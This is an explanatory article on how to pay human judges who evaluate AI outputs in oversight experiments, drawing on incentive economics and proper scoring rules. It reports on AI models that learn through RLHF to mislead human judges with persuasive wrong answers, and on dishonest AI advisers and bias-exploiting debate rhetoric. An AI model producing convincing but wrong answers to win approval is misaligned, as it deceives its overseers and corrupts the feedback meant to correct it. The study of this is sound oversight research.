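# Paying human judges of AI outputs: bonuses, scoring rules and resistance to persuasive wrong answers

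## What is a human judge of AI outputs asked to do, and what can payment change?

A human judge of AI outputs decides whether an AI system's answer is right, or which of two competing arguments supports the right answer. AI companies use such verdicts in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are. This is part of a wider problem, called scalable oversight, of how people can supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Researchers who study it hire judges, often through crowdwork sites such as Prolific, and must choose how to pay them. The central question here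 is whether a better pay scheme makes judges harder to mislead.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an early case for experiments on judges. They argued that any training method built on human judgment depends on facts about people that machine-learning research can't supply, and they asked whether people are good enough judges. Their suggestions for improving judges include practice, debiasing, expert panels and tournaments, but not pay.

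### One question about a space pilot

The running example is a question from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). It asks what clearly shows the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot in a science-fiction story. The correct option is that he doesn't realise people in the Kudos Room, a bar for society's elite, would treat him as a celebrity. The other option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

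The argument for the gold watch is plausible. Si's profession prized a high standard of living and symbols of prestige, while Si wanted only enough money for necessities. Three quotations from the story support this, including one in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch. A freelance writer wrote this argument, but suppose an AI had written it for a judge who has never read the story. She would face a persuasive wrong answer, meaning a false answer that comes with arguments or evidence that make it look right. She could still find a reason to doubt it if she noticed that none of the three quotations describes how Si behaved at the banquet.

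The experimenters know which option is right because the question comes with an answer key, which they hide from the judge. Irving and Askell start with keyed questions because without a separate source of truth, nobody can tell whether the judge got it right. The setup looks artificial, since oversight matters most where nobody has a key. Irving and Askell also require that the false answer be plausible, since otherwise the honest debater wins trivially, and that the judge be able to check some facts. Their example of a hopeless debate is one about a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

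Many oversight experiments draw on QuALITY, the collection of long reading passages that contains Si's story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used only its harder questions, which most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and every reader got right with unlimited time. For each question, they kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The answer key was still imperfect, since people who had read the stories rated the answer marked correct as entirely arguable about 10% of the time, and the researchers put the realistic ceiling for a judge's accuracy at about 92.5%.

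### Debate and consultancy

The judge can receive the AI's case in two main formats. In a debate, two AIs or people argue for opposite answers before her. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three-round debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Both AI debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each round, the debaters saw the earlier rounds and wrote their arguments at the same time, and a software tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Supporters of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Si's case, the opponent can point out that the gold-watch argument stops before the banquet.

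In a consultancy, a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, which may be wrong. The judge can ask questions, but nobody else is there to point out what the adviser leaves out. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst-case version of RLHF, where one person faces one unreliable expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens it to ordinary use, in which a user decides whether to accept one model's answer.

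The comparison isn't entirely fair to consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not endorse can make the format artificially weak. A consultancy experiment measures how judges cope when the adviser is wrong, not how often real advisers are wrong.

Under those rules, human judges have generally been more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Michael and colleagues, using human debaters, found that 84% of verdicts were correct after debate and 74% after consultancy. Khan and colleagues, using AI debaters, found 88% and 78%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked lay judges about scientific and technological developments before and after they heard the arguments. Debate raised accuracy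 from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after) and made the judges more confident. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit when judges saw one argument per side and neither side could reply.

### How to tell whether a judge did well

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. In a consultancy, it is the average of accuracy when the adviser is right and accuracy when the adviser is wrong. A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

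The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepted as right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave judges three minutes with a QuALITY passage, a model's chosen answer and its argument. One version of RLHF training made the model more convincing but barely more accurate, and the false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The rate needs to be read alongside the judge's accuracy, since a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

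The rate of following a misleading adviser is the share of consultancies with an adviser arguing for the wrong answer in which the judge chooses that answer. With two options, this is the same as the false positive rate, except that the experimenter has assigned the adviser to mislead. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human advisers persuaded judges 40% of the time. GPT-4, in the same role in 2023, persuaded them 13% of the time, which reflects how poorly the model lied more than how alert the judges were.

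Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a judge says "80%" on fifty questions, about forty of those answers should be right. A common summary is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the two quantities between the bars are the share of right answers and the mean stated confidence in that bin. An error of zero means perfect calibration. Michael and colleagues found errors of 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy, and judges in every format were overconfident when they claimed 90% or more. A judge can have a low error without being useful. For example, a judge who picks at random on every two-option question and states 50% confidence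 is well calibrated, but their picks don't help identify the right answer.

### The forms of payment

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus and 47 combined the two. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results. Most of the examples below come from this review.

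- Flat pay is a fixed sum per task or per hour, whatever the judge answers. One study paid everyone $2.50.
- A per-correct bonus adds money for each answer that matches the key, such as £0.50 per right answer.
- A threshold bonus pays only above a set score. One study paid $1 for taking part and $5 more for overall accuracy above 65%. A participant who is sure of clearing the bar, or sure of missing it, has no further financial reason to try.
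- A penalty takes money away for a wrong answer. One scheme gave 5 cents for a correct prediction and took 2 cents for an incorrect one. On a two-option question a blind guess still earns 1.5 cents on average, so this penalty would not persuade anybody to abstain, that is, to decline to answer, even where the rules allowed it.
- A ranking prize goes to the best performers relative to the others, such as the two annotators who made the most virtual money in a game.
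- A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the true outcome into a payment. The Brier rule, for instance, can pay $1 minus the squared gap between the two. A judge who puts 70% on the Kudos Room earns 91 cents, and would have earned 51 cents had the gold watch been right. Rules of this type are "proper" when stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score.
- Pay for rationales rewards the judge's written reasons for a verdict, usually after somebody has graded them. One study came near this when it promised a bonus for the thoroughness of participants' evaluations (and then quietly paid everyone).

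All but flat pay and pay for rationales normally need an answer key.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Suppose the judge picks the gold watch. She may not have tried, and may have only skimmed the argument or deferred, meaning that she adopted the AI's answer without checking it. Pride or conscience might motivate her to try harder, but flat pay gives her no financial reason to, whereas a bonus for each correct answer does. If careful reading would raise her chance of being right from 50% to 80%, a 50-cent bonus makes the reading worth 15 cents to her on average, and whether she bothers depends on how long it takes.

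Alternatively, she may have misreported what she believes. Perhaps she is 60% confident in the watch but enters 100%, because her pay doesn't depend on the number or because the scheme rewards boldness. Wen and colleagues warn against treating their judges' confidence figures as true probabilities, because their bonuses deliberately discouraged the 50% option. Pay can also distort the verdict itself. If a judge is paid for each answer marked correct and thinks the question writer made a mistake, she earns the bonus by guessing the writer's wrong answer instead of giving her own. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence, but not the incentive to match a wrong answer key.

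The remaining possibility is that she tried, reported honestly, and was misled. She read every line, found the quotations convincing, and believes the watch is the right answer. Pay directly affects effort and reporting, but it has no such direct effect on whether she is misled. The bonus gives her a reason to choose the answer she thinks most likely, and she is already doing that.

A bonus might still help indirectly, by giving her a reason to check again. If she thinks she is right with probability p and the bonus is b, she can expect to gain at most b × (1 − p) from further checking. At 60% confidence, a 50-cent bonus makes a second look worth up to 20 cents. Once a good argument has raised her confidence to 95%, it is worth at most 2.5 cents. A persuasive wrong answer therefore changes her mind and also makes checking seem like a waste of time. A bonus ten times larger would raise the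 maximum to 25 cents, but even that only works if she still has some doubt and has something to check, so no bonus would help with the hidden coin.

The three failures are hard to separate in real data. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of roughly two dozen wrong verdicts in each of their human formats, sometimes giving a case several tags. In debates, 38% of the errors involved a judge who missed a clear argument from the honest side, and 29% involved a dishonest debater who exploited the judge's false intuition. In consultancies, the most common problem, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Missing a clear argument looks like a lapse of attention, which money might fix, but failing to get evidence from a dishonest adviser looks much less like one. A quarter of the debate errors came from judges who stopped after a single round, and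 the researchers suggest a stronger incentive for correctness as one remedy. But a judge may stop early because she is lazy or because she is already convinced, and the transcript doesn't show which.

The clearest recent case of apparently honest error is in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Its 369 judges each read an AI debate about a detective story and earned extra money for naming the real culprit. The researchers rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the true one and sometimes the false one, to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or padding. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the result applies to rhetoric chosen because it seemed likely to work. They also excluded people who failed a check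 on the story or read implausibly fast, so skimming is a less likely explanation, though some judges may still have read half-heartedly. Only 30% of those who saw a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had been rewritten, and they chose that side less often than those who couldn't (48% against 63%).

Those judges had a financial reason to be right, but rhetoric still swayed them. The experiment can't show whether the bonus reduced that effect a little or not at all, because every judge was offered the same one.

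## Does paying for correct answers make people work harder and judge better?

Economists and psychologists have tested the effect of bonuses for decades by offering different people different amounts for the same task. Most of these tasks were unrelated to AI, such as proofreading, memory tests and IQ questions. Bonuses raised accuracy in some experiments, had no effect in many, and made people do worse in a few. Much of this apparent disagreement goes away when we separate effort from performance, as in a simple economic model.

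### How long does a judge keep reading?

Suppose a judge spends e minutes on a question. Her chance of being right is a(e), which normally rises as she reads more. The minutes cost her c(e), in tedium and lost time, which we can measure in cents. If a correct answer earns a bonus of b, her expected gain is

b·a(e) − c(e)

and to make that as large as possible she keeps reading until

b·a′(e) = c′(e)

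Here a′(e) is the accuracy that one more minute would add, and c′(e) is what that minute would cost her. Another minute earns her more than it costs only before this point.

Suppose a judge can read the story while answering the question about Si Pond and the gold watch. Her accuracy starts at 50% and rises by 3 percentage points with each minute of reading, up to 80% after ten minutes. Reading gets more tedious as she goes on, so after e minutes she needs about 0.5 × e cents to make another minute worthwhile. With a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, another minute adds 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 cents to her expected bonus, so she stops after three minutes, at 59% accuracy. If the experimenter doubles the bonus to $1, another minute adds 3 cents, and she stops after six minutes, at 68%. The average bonus paid per question rises from 29.5 cents to 68 cents, and accuracy rises by nine percentage points.

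If the judge has only one page of argument and can't read the story, she still gains 3 points of accuracy a minute for the first three minutes. By then she has learned all she can from the page, and her accuracy stays at 59%. If she knows this, she stops after three minutes whatever the bonus is. But if she thinks each further minute still adds 3 points, the $1 bonus keeps her reading for six minutes. The larger bonus then doubles her reading time and the experimenter's bill without making her more accurate.

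So the judge's effort depends on how much she thinks another minute would help, while her accuracy depends on how much it really helps. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) makes a similar distinction for people taking an IQ test, between the "technology" that turns time into performance and the preferences that decide how much time people spend. A bonus changes the reward for spending time but doesn't make that time more productive. A researcher who records only how long judges spend on a question would therefore think the bonus had worked in both examples above.

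Taken literally, the model implies that a judge on flat pay (b = 0) makes no effort, which is plainly false of most people. Many enjoy a puzzle or take pride in getting it right, and they would enjoy the first few minutes of work even without a bonus. An experimenter who offers a bonus is therefore adding it to whatever motivation the judges already have.

### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which researchers varied how much people could earn by performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, but higher pay often narrowed the spread of results, probably because fewer people gave thoughtless answers. Going from no performance pay to a little made a difference more often than going from a little to a lot. The count is rough because Camerer and Hogarth used studies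 they happened to know plus those from four economics journals. They invited readers to treat the paper as an informed essay.

Libby and Lipe (1992) showed people 28 controls that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some participants got a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered, with an extra $5 for each of the top five performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer. When they had to recall the controls from memory, they got 12.0 right, against 9.8 for the flat-pay group. When they only had to recognise the controls on a longer list, the incentive pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8). Extra effort helps people recall items much more than it helps them recognise items they are shown.

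Extra effort can also be wasted because people are already doing about as well as they can. Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska (1968) had people listen to strings of four digits and repeat them with 0 or 1 added to each digit. Higher pay made their pupils dilate more, a physical sign of mental effort, but they were already getting 88% right at the low rate and did no better at the high one. Real money also didn't improve the bids in Samuelson and Bazerman (1985), because the bidding problem was so difficult that hardly anyone could find the right answer, however much they were paid.

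In a few studies the paid group did worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to use students' grades to predict which of them had won honours. They gave participants a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants with no performance pay mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those paid 10 cents per correct prediction tended to use their own judgment instead, and got 63%. The gap is small, and Camerer and Hogarth thought findings of this kind needed replication. The same could plausibly happen to a judge who sees an AI's recommendation, since a bonus for being right gives her a reason to think for herself even when the advice is more accurate than her own judgment.

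Camerer and Hogarth explained the mixed results by adding "cognitive capital" to the usual explanation, effort. Cognitive capital is the know-how, tricks and experience that a person brings to a task. Effort helps only if she has the skills the task requires, and she is unlikely to acquire them during a one-hour experiment. Awasthi and Pratt (1990), for example, paid people about $2.42 (in 1997 money) for each judgment problem they solved. Participants took 5.7 minutes instead of 4.2, but the share making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among those who scored high on one psychological test of perception, it fell from 44% to 21%. The extra time seems to have helped the others very little.

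Camerer and Hogarth could compare money with experience in a few of the studies, and one session of practice had about the same effect as at least tripling the incentive. Most of those studies were of markets and auctions, so the ratio may be quite different for judging arguments. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter who wants better verdicts should consider paying for practice, one of Irving and Askell's suggestions, before raising the bonus.

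### When a small bonus is worse than none

The best-known evidence that a bonus can backfire comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All* (1998; journal version 2000). They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test much like an IQ test. Everyone got 60 shekels for coming. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, or about 3, 29 and 86 US cents at 3.5 shekels to the dollar.

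| Bonus per correct answer | Average score out of 50 | Students scoring below 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

The students with the tiny bonus did worse than those with none, and tripling the largest bonus that helped brought no further improvement. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected for charity door to door. Pairs with no reward collected 239 shekels on average, pairs who could keep 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs who could keep 10% collected 219.

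Economists and psychologists call it crowding out when a payment weakens the reasons people already had for doing something. Gneezy and Rustichini thought the offer of money changed how the students saw the task, from helping with a study or testing themselves to doing a job that, at 3 cents an answer, paid very badly. In the model, offering b also makes the work less attractive, so c(e) goes up, and a small b isn't enough to make up for that.

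The result is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference between no bonus and the tiny bonus was not significant at the usual 5% level in either the test experiment (p = 0.09) or the charity one (p = 0.10). Much of the difference comes from students who hardly tried. Eight of the 40 with the tiny bonus scored zero, compared with four of the 40 without one. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everybody who scored below 16, the averages were 33.1 without a bonus and 30.7 with the tiny one, and the difference was not statistically significant. There is much clearer evidence that students did better with a decent bonus than with a tiny one (p = 0.0004).

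Rydval and Ortmann (2004) reanalysed the same scores in *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings* and argued that ability mattered more than pay. The median scores of any two groups differed by at most 13 correct answers. Within the 1-shekel group, the scores of the middle half of students also spanned 13 correct answers, and the gap between the worst and best students was more than 30. Their argument assumes that students on the same pay tried about equally hard, which nobody measured.

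Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026) cites a 2024 replication by Asulin, Heller and Munichor among studies with similar results. In a related paper, Heyman and Ariely argued in 2004 that people respond differently to cash and to gifts as rewards for helping. Imada and colleagues repeated one of the 2004 studies in 2022 with 3,302 online participants. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed, although the new participants did respond more to the size of a reward when it was cash.

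Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave, and could pass on 0.1 shekel of it as a bonus. Forty-six chose to pay the bonus, although it would probably have lost them money through both the payment and the lower score. Researchers who set a judge's bonus by instinct, as most of those in Kaur and colleagues' review seem to have done, could make the same mistake.

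Some people don't care much about modest sums. Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, offered 1,116 people, mostly academics and PhD students, a choice of rewards for a seven-minute survey: a $5 gift card, a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card, or nothing. Eighteen per cent chose nothing, including about 1% of those under 30 and almost half of those aged 60 and over. This suggests that a few dollars may not make senior experts concentrate when they are hired as judges, but the study didn't test a bonus for accuracy. The reward didn't depend on the quality of people's answers, and gift cards are less convenient than cash.

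### Why crowdwork experiments disagree

Crowdworkers are more like the people who judge AI outputs in most experiments. They signed up to earn money, so they may have less enthusiasm that pay could crowd out. But early studies of whether better pay improved their work were discouraging.

Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where anyone can do small tasks for pay. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but did not do them any better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring. Workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else. A simpler explanation may be that a higher rate per task gives workers a reason to do more tasks, but gives them a reason to do each one well only if they think bad work won't be paid. Camerer and Hogarth describe a similar pattern in Jenkins and colleagues'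 review of 47 studies. Performance pay usually increased how much people produced, but only six of the studies measured quality, and in those the effects on quality were weak.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes for crowdworkers who rated content, and found that the quality of the work differed little between schemes. Of the four schemes that tied pay to performance, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers produced results significantly different from the control group's. Yin and colleagues (2013) offered bonuses of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, and found that the larger bonuses worked no better than the smaller ones.

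In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to explain why some studies found an effect and others didn't. They noted that Shaw and colleagues had offered a bonus of only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents, which may have been too small to motivate workers. Yin and colleagues had a base payment of only 1 cent, so even their smallest bonus was four times the base payment and may already have got workers to do their best. They also had no group without a bonus to compare with.

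Ho and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk with a 50-cent base payment. In the main one, 1,000 workers looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. Some could earn a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers who weren't offered a bonus.

A follow-up with 451 workers varied the size of the bonus. Five cents made no visible difference, whereas a tiny bonus seems to have done harm in Haifa. Fifty cents helped, and $1 helped only slightly more. The threshold for earning the bonus mattered less, as long as workers thought they could reach it. Requiring workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes gave similar results, while requiring them to find all of the mistakes gave no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

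The researchers also tried the bonus on three other tasks.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better under flat pay? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Saying whether 20 pairs of pictures were identical | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Better than every other pay scheme tried |
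| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

The bonus worked on the two tasks where workers who took longer also did better. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive, which in the model means that a′(e) is still well above zero at the point where people would otherwise stop. The handwriting task was too easy, since workers on flat pay already got 95.2% of the words right. In the speech task, workers got only 75.4% of the words right, which left room to improve, but replaying a word that someone can't make out often doesn't make it clearer. More effort may also do little to help a judge who has been persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer.

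Four tasks aren't many to base a rule on, and the link between time and quality is only a correlation. Slow workers may do better because they are conscientious, in which case making careless workers slow down would improve their work less than the figures imply. The correlation could also understate the benefit of listening again, if the people who struggled most with the accents also took the longest. But the bonus was randomly assigned, and it failed on the speech task at all three accuracy thresholds that Ho and colleagues tried.

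Giving everybody an extra dollar unconditionally led workers to find 1.3 more mistakes, the same improvement as the bonus produced, but it cost $1.50 per worker, against an average of 97 cents with the bonus. The extra dollar probably helped because workers could still lose it. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can reject work they don't like, and then the worker loses both the payment and some of her reputation on the site. When Ho and colleagues promised workers the base payment for finding a single mistake, those without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers who had no such promise. Flat pay on a crowdwork site evidently includes an incentive, and removing it reduced performance by about as much as adding a bonus improved it. With the 75% bonus on offer, the promise made no significant difference.

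Ho and colleagues put these beliefs into a model of their own, in which a worker chooses the quality q of her work to maximise

p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and the two probabilities are the worker's estimates of how likely work of that quality is to earn each one. If she expects to get the base payment whatever she does, raising it has no effect on quality. If she thinks sloppy work will cost her the base payment, she already has a reason to be careful, and a bonus may add little.

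Workers who needed to find 25% of the mistakes that others had found did better, by 1.9 mistakes, than workers who needed to find five. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were nearly the same. But workers didn't know the total, and those with the percentage target may have done better because they guessed that they needed more than five.

The same thing could happen to judges of AI. If an experimenter promises judges their fee whatever they answer, any bonus has to make up for the incentive that this promise removes. If the judges think that too many wrong verdicts will get their work rejected, the "flat pay" group already has a financial incentive to be accurate, so comparing it with a bonus group will understate the bonus's effect.

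### Do very large bonuses correct mistakes in reasoning?

Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which people broke a rule of rational choice at low stakes, as a well-specified psychological theory predicted, and then obeyed it at high stakes. They put this as a challenge to fellow economists, who often objected that these sums are trivial and that people would think clearly if something serious were at stake.

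Enke and co-authors (2023) tested this with unusually high stakes in a Nairobi laboratory, where research money goes further. As Gneezy describes it, participants worked on problems that tend to bring out well-known reasoning biases. The stakes were hypothetical, normal laboratory pay for a few hours, or more than a month's pay. At the highest stakes, people spent 40% longer on their answers, but their performance improved slightly or not at all.

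This is close to the example of the judge who keeps rereading a page after she has learned all she can from it. Participants must have thought more time would help, or they wouldn't have spent it. Nobody was trying to mislead them, whereas a judge who faces a persuasive wrong answer has to deal with both her own intuitions and an argument written to sound right. If a month's pay did so little to help people overcome their own intuitions, it's hard to believe that 50 cents would do much to help them resist such an argument. This is an inference from one kind of task to another, however, and a judge may have help that a person stuck on a reasoning problem lacks, such as an opposing debater or a text to check.

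Other evidence suggests that paying for correct answers can reduce errors. Charness and colleagues (2010) paid people modest sums for right answers to questions that often elicit the conjunction fallacy, which means rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. Far fewer people made this error than in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiments. Part of that comparison is between studies with different participants, so it is less decisive than a test that varies only the pay. Still, some errors that look like fixed features of human reasoning may partly result from a lack of effort.

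Ariely and colleagues (2009) found that very large bonuses could lower performance on tasks that draw on memory, creativity or motor skill, an effect known as choking under pressure. Higher stakes also had an unexpected effect in a 2025 experiment by Gneezy and colleagues on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that conflicts with standard economic theory. People departed further from the theory as the stakes rose. This is weaker evidence about judges than a result from a task with a right answer would be, because the paradox concerns what people prefer.

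### Does trying harder help a judge of AI?

Whether a bonus could improve verdicts on AI outputs depends first on how fast accuracy rises with effort, which varies a lot between experiments. It can rise very fast when judges can read the story, since readers with enough time could answer even the harder QuALITY questions. A bonus that persuaded judges to read for longer would probably work well there, if the rules allowed it. Under a limit like Wen and colleagues' three minutes, a bonus might make judges concentrate harder, but it can't give them more time.

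A judge who sees only the arguments and a few quotations has less to gain from reading further. In a debate she can ask for another round, though some of the judges who chose the wrong answer in Michael and colleagues' study had not done so. In a consultancy with a dishonest adviser, another round may only bring more misleading arguments.

Ho and colleagues suggest running a small, cheap pilot on flat pay before spending money on bonuses, and plotting the time each worker took against the quality of the work. For judges of AI, the plot would need separate lines for right and wrong outputs. Suppose that judges believe a consultant more the longer they listen to him, so the share who accept his answer rises from 60% to 70%. Accuracy then rises by 10 points when he is right and falls by 10 points when he is wrong. If he is wrong half the time, average accuracy stays at 50%, and a single line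 through all the data would be flat. The experimenter would conclude that effort made no difference, even though a bonus for effort would make judges easier to mislead.

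## How can a judge be paid to state confidence honestly, and does it work?

A bonus for each correct answer shows which answer a judge thinks is more likely, but not how confident the judge is. Suppose one judge is 55% sure that the Kudos Room answer about Si Pond is right, and another is 95% sure. If the bonus is b, a judge who thinks an answer has probability p of being right expects to earn p × b by choosing it and (1 − p) × b by choosing the other. Choosing it earns more on average whenever p is above 50%, so both judges choose the Kudos Room and their verdicts look the same. An overseer would like to tell them apart, since the 55% verdict probably needs a second opinion.

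The experimenter could also ask for a percentage, but if the bonus depends only on the verdict, judges earn the same whatever percentage they enter. Paying them one cent for each percentage point they put on the right answer is worse. Under this "linear" rule, anyone more than 50% confident in an answer does best by claiming to be certain. For example, a judge who is 70% confident in an answer expects to earn 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents if she enters 70%, but 70 cents if she enters 100%.

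### From bets to scoring rules

A better method starts from a menu of bets. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides on experimental economics, Healy (2026) builds it from a 1971 paper by Leonard Savage. If a judge can choose between $100 if an answer is right and $100 if it is wrong, her choice shows which side of 50% she is on. Suppose a third option pays $75 for certain. If she doesn't care about risk, she takes the sure money when her belief that the answer is right is between 25% and 75%, so her choice puts her in one of three groups. More bets make the groups narrower, and a bet for every percentage reveals her belief to the nearest point.

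A scoring rule is a menu of bets. Under the one-dollar Brier rule, entering 70% means choosing a bet that pays 91 cents if the answer is right and 51 cents if it is wrong. Each bet's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the judge's belief. The upper edge of these lines shows the expected value of the best bet at each belief, and it forms a convex curve. Savage showed that a rule is proper exactly when its bets are tangents to such a curve.

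It is easy to check that the Brier rule, also called the quadratic rule, is proper. Let the outcome be 1 if the Kudos Room is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the probability the judge reports. She earns 1 − (outcome − q)² dollars. If she really believes p, her expected pay is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

which multiplies out to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports. It is zero when q = p and reduces her pay for any other report, so she earns the most by reporting honestly.

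The logarithmic rule scores the judge by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the answer that was in fact right. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Her expected score is

p × log₂ q + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − q)

Apart from a constant factor, the slope of this expression in q is (p − q) / [q(1 − q)]. It is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at q = p. As *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) sets out, an experimenter can multiply either rule by a positive number, or add a sum that depends only on the outcome, and honest reporting will still maximize the expected score.

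Under a proper scoring rule, a judge expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes, even if the belief is false. If the gold-watch argument has made her 95% sure of the watch, she should enter 95%. Because the watch is the wrong answer, she earns about 10 cents, but she learns that only afterwards. The experimenter gets a truthful record of her mistake, which at least helps to separate judges who were misled from judges who misreported.

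### How much does exaggeration cost?

Suppose a judge is 70% confident in an answer but reports 90%. Under the one-dollar quadratic rule, her expected pay falls from $0.79 to $0.75, a loss of (0.9 − 0.7)² = $0.04. Under the log rule, her expected score falls from −0.88 to −1.10, a loss of about 0.22 bits. Smaller exaggerations reduce her expected pay or score by much less.

| Report by a judge who believes 70% | Expected loss, quadratic rule ($1) | Expected loss, log rule |
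|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 cents | 0.01 bits |
| 80% | 1 cent | 0.04 bits |
| 90% | 4 cents | 0.22 bits |
| 100% | 9 cents | Unlimited |

Under the quadratic rule, a judge earns the most on average by stating her true confidence, but she loses little by exaggerating slightly. The loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so rounding 70% up to 80% loses her one cent on average. A loss that small may not stop her if she wants to look decisive or just finds it quicker to drag a slider to the end.

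A different formula can't fix this. Healy proves that if payments must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, no proper rule penalises small lies more heavily than the quadratic rule at every belief. The cost of a small misreport depends on how sharply the convex curve bends at the judge's belief, and a cap on payments limits the total bending between 0% and 100%. The quadratic rule spreads that bending evenly, so a rule that penalises lies more around 70% must penalise them less somewhere else. The remaining option is to raise the stakes. With $10 in place of $1, the same ten-point exaggeration costs ten cents.

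The log rule is harsher on false certainty, which makes it hard to pay in cash. A judge who reports 99% and is wrong scores −6.6 bits, and at 99.9% she scores about −10. At 100% her loss is unlimited. An experimenter who pays a dollar a bit could refuse reports above 99% and start each judge with $6.64 per question so that nobody ends up in debt. But then a judge who knows nothing and enters 50% keeps $5.64, and a judge who is 99.9% sure cannot report it. This problem disappears if the score only counts as points, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, where judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored.

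### When should a judge decline to answer?

Some experimenters don't need an exact percentage. They only want judges to answer when they are reasonably sure, and a simple payment scheme can do this. Suppose a right answer earns b, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining earns a. A judge who gives her preferred answer probability p expects p × b − (1 − p) × c from answering. This beats a when

p > (a + c) / (b + c)

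The $75 option in Healy's menu is a special case with b = 100, c = 0 and a = 75, so its threshold is 75%. The earlier scheme, with a 5-cent bonus and a 2-cent penalty, has a threshold of 2/7, or about 29%, if abstaining earns nothing.

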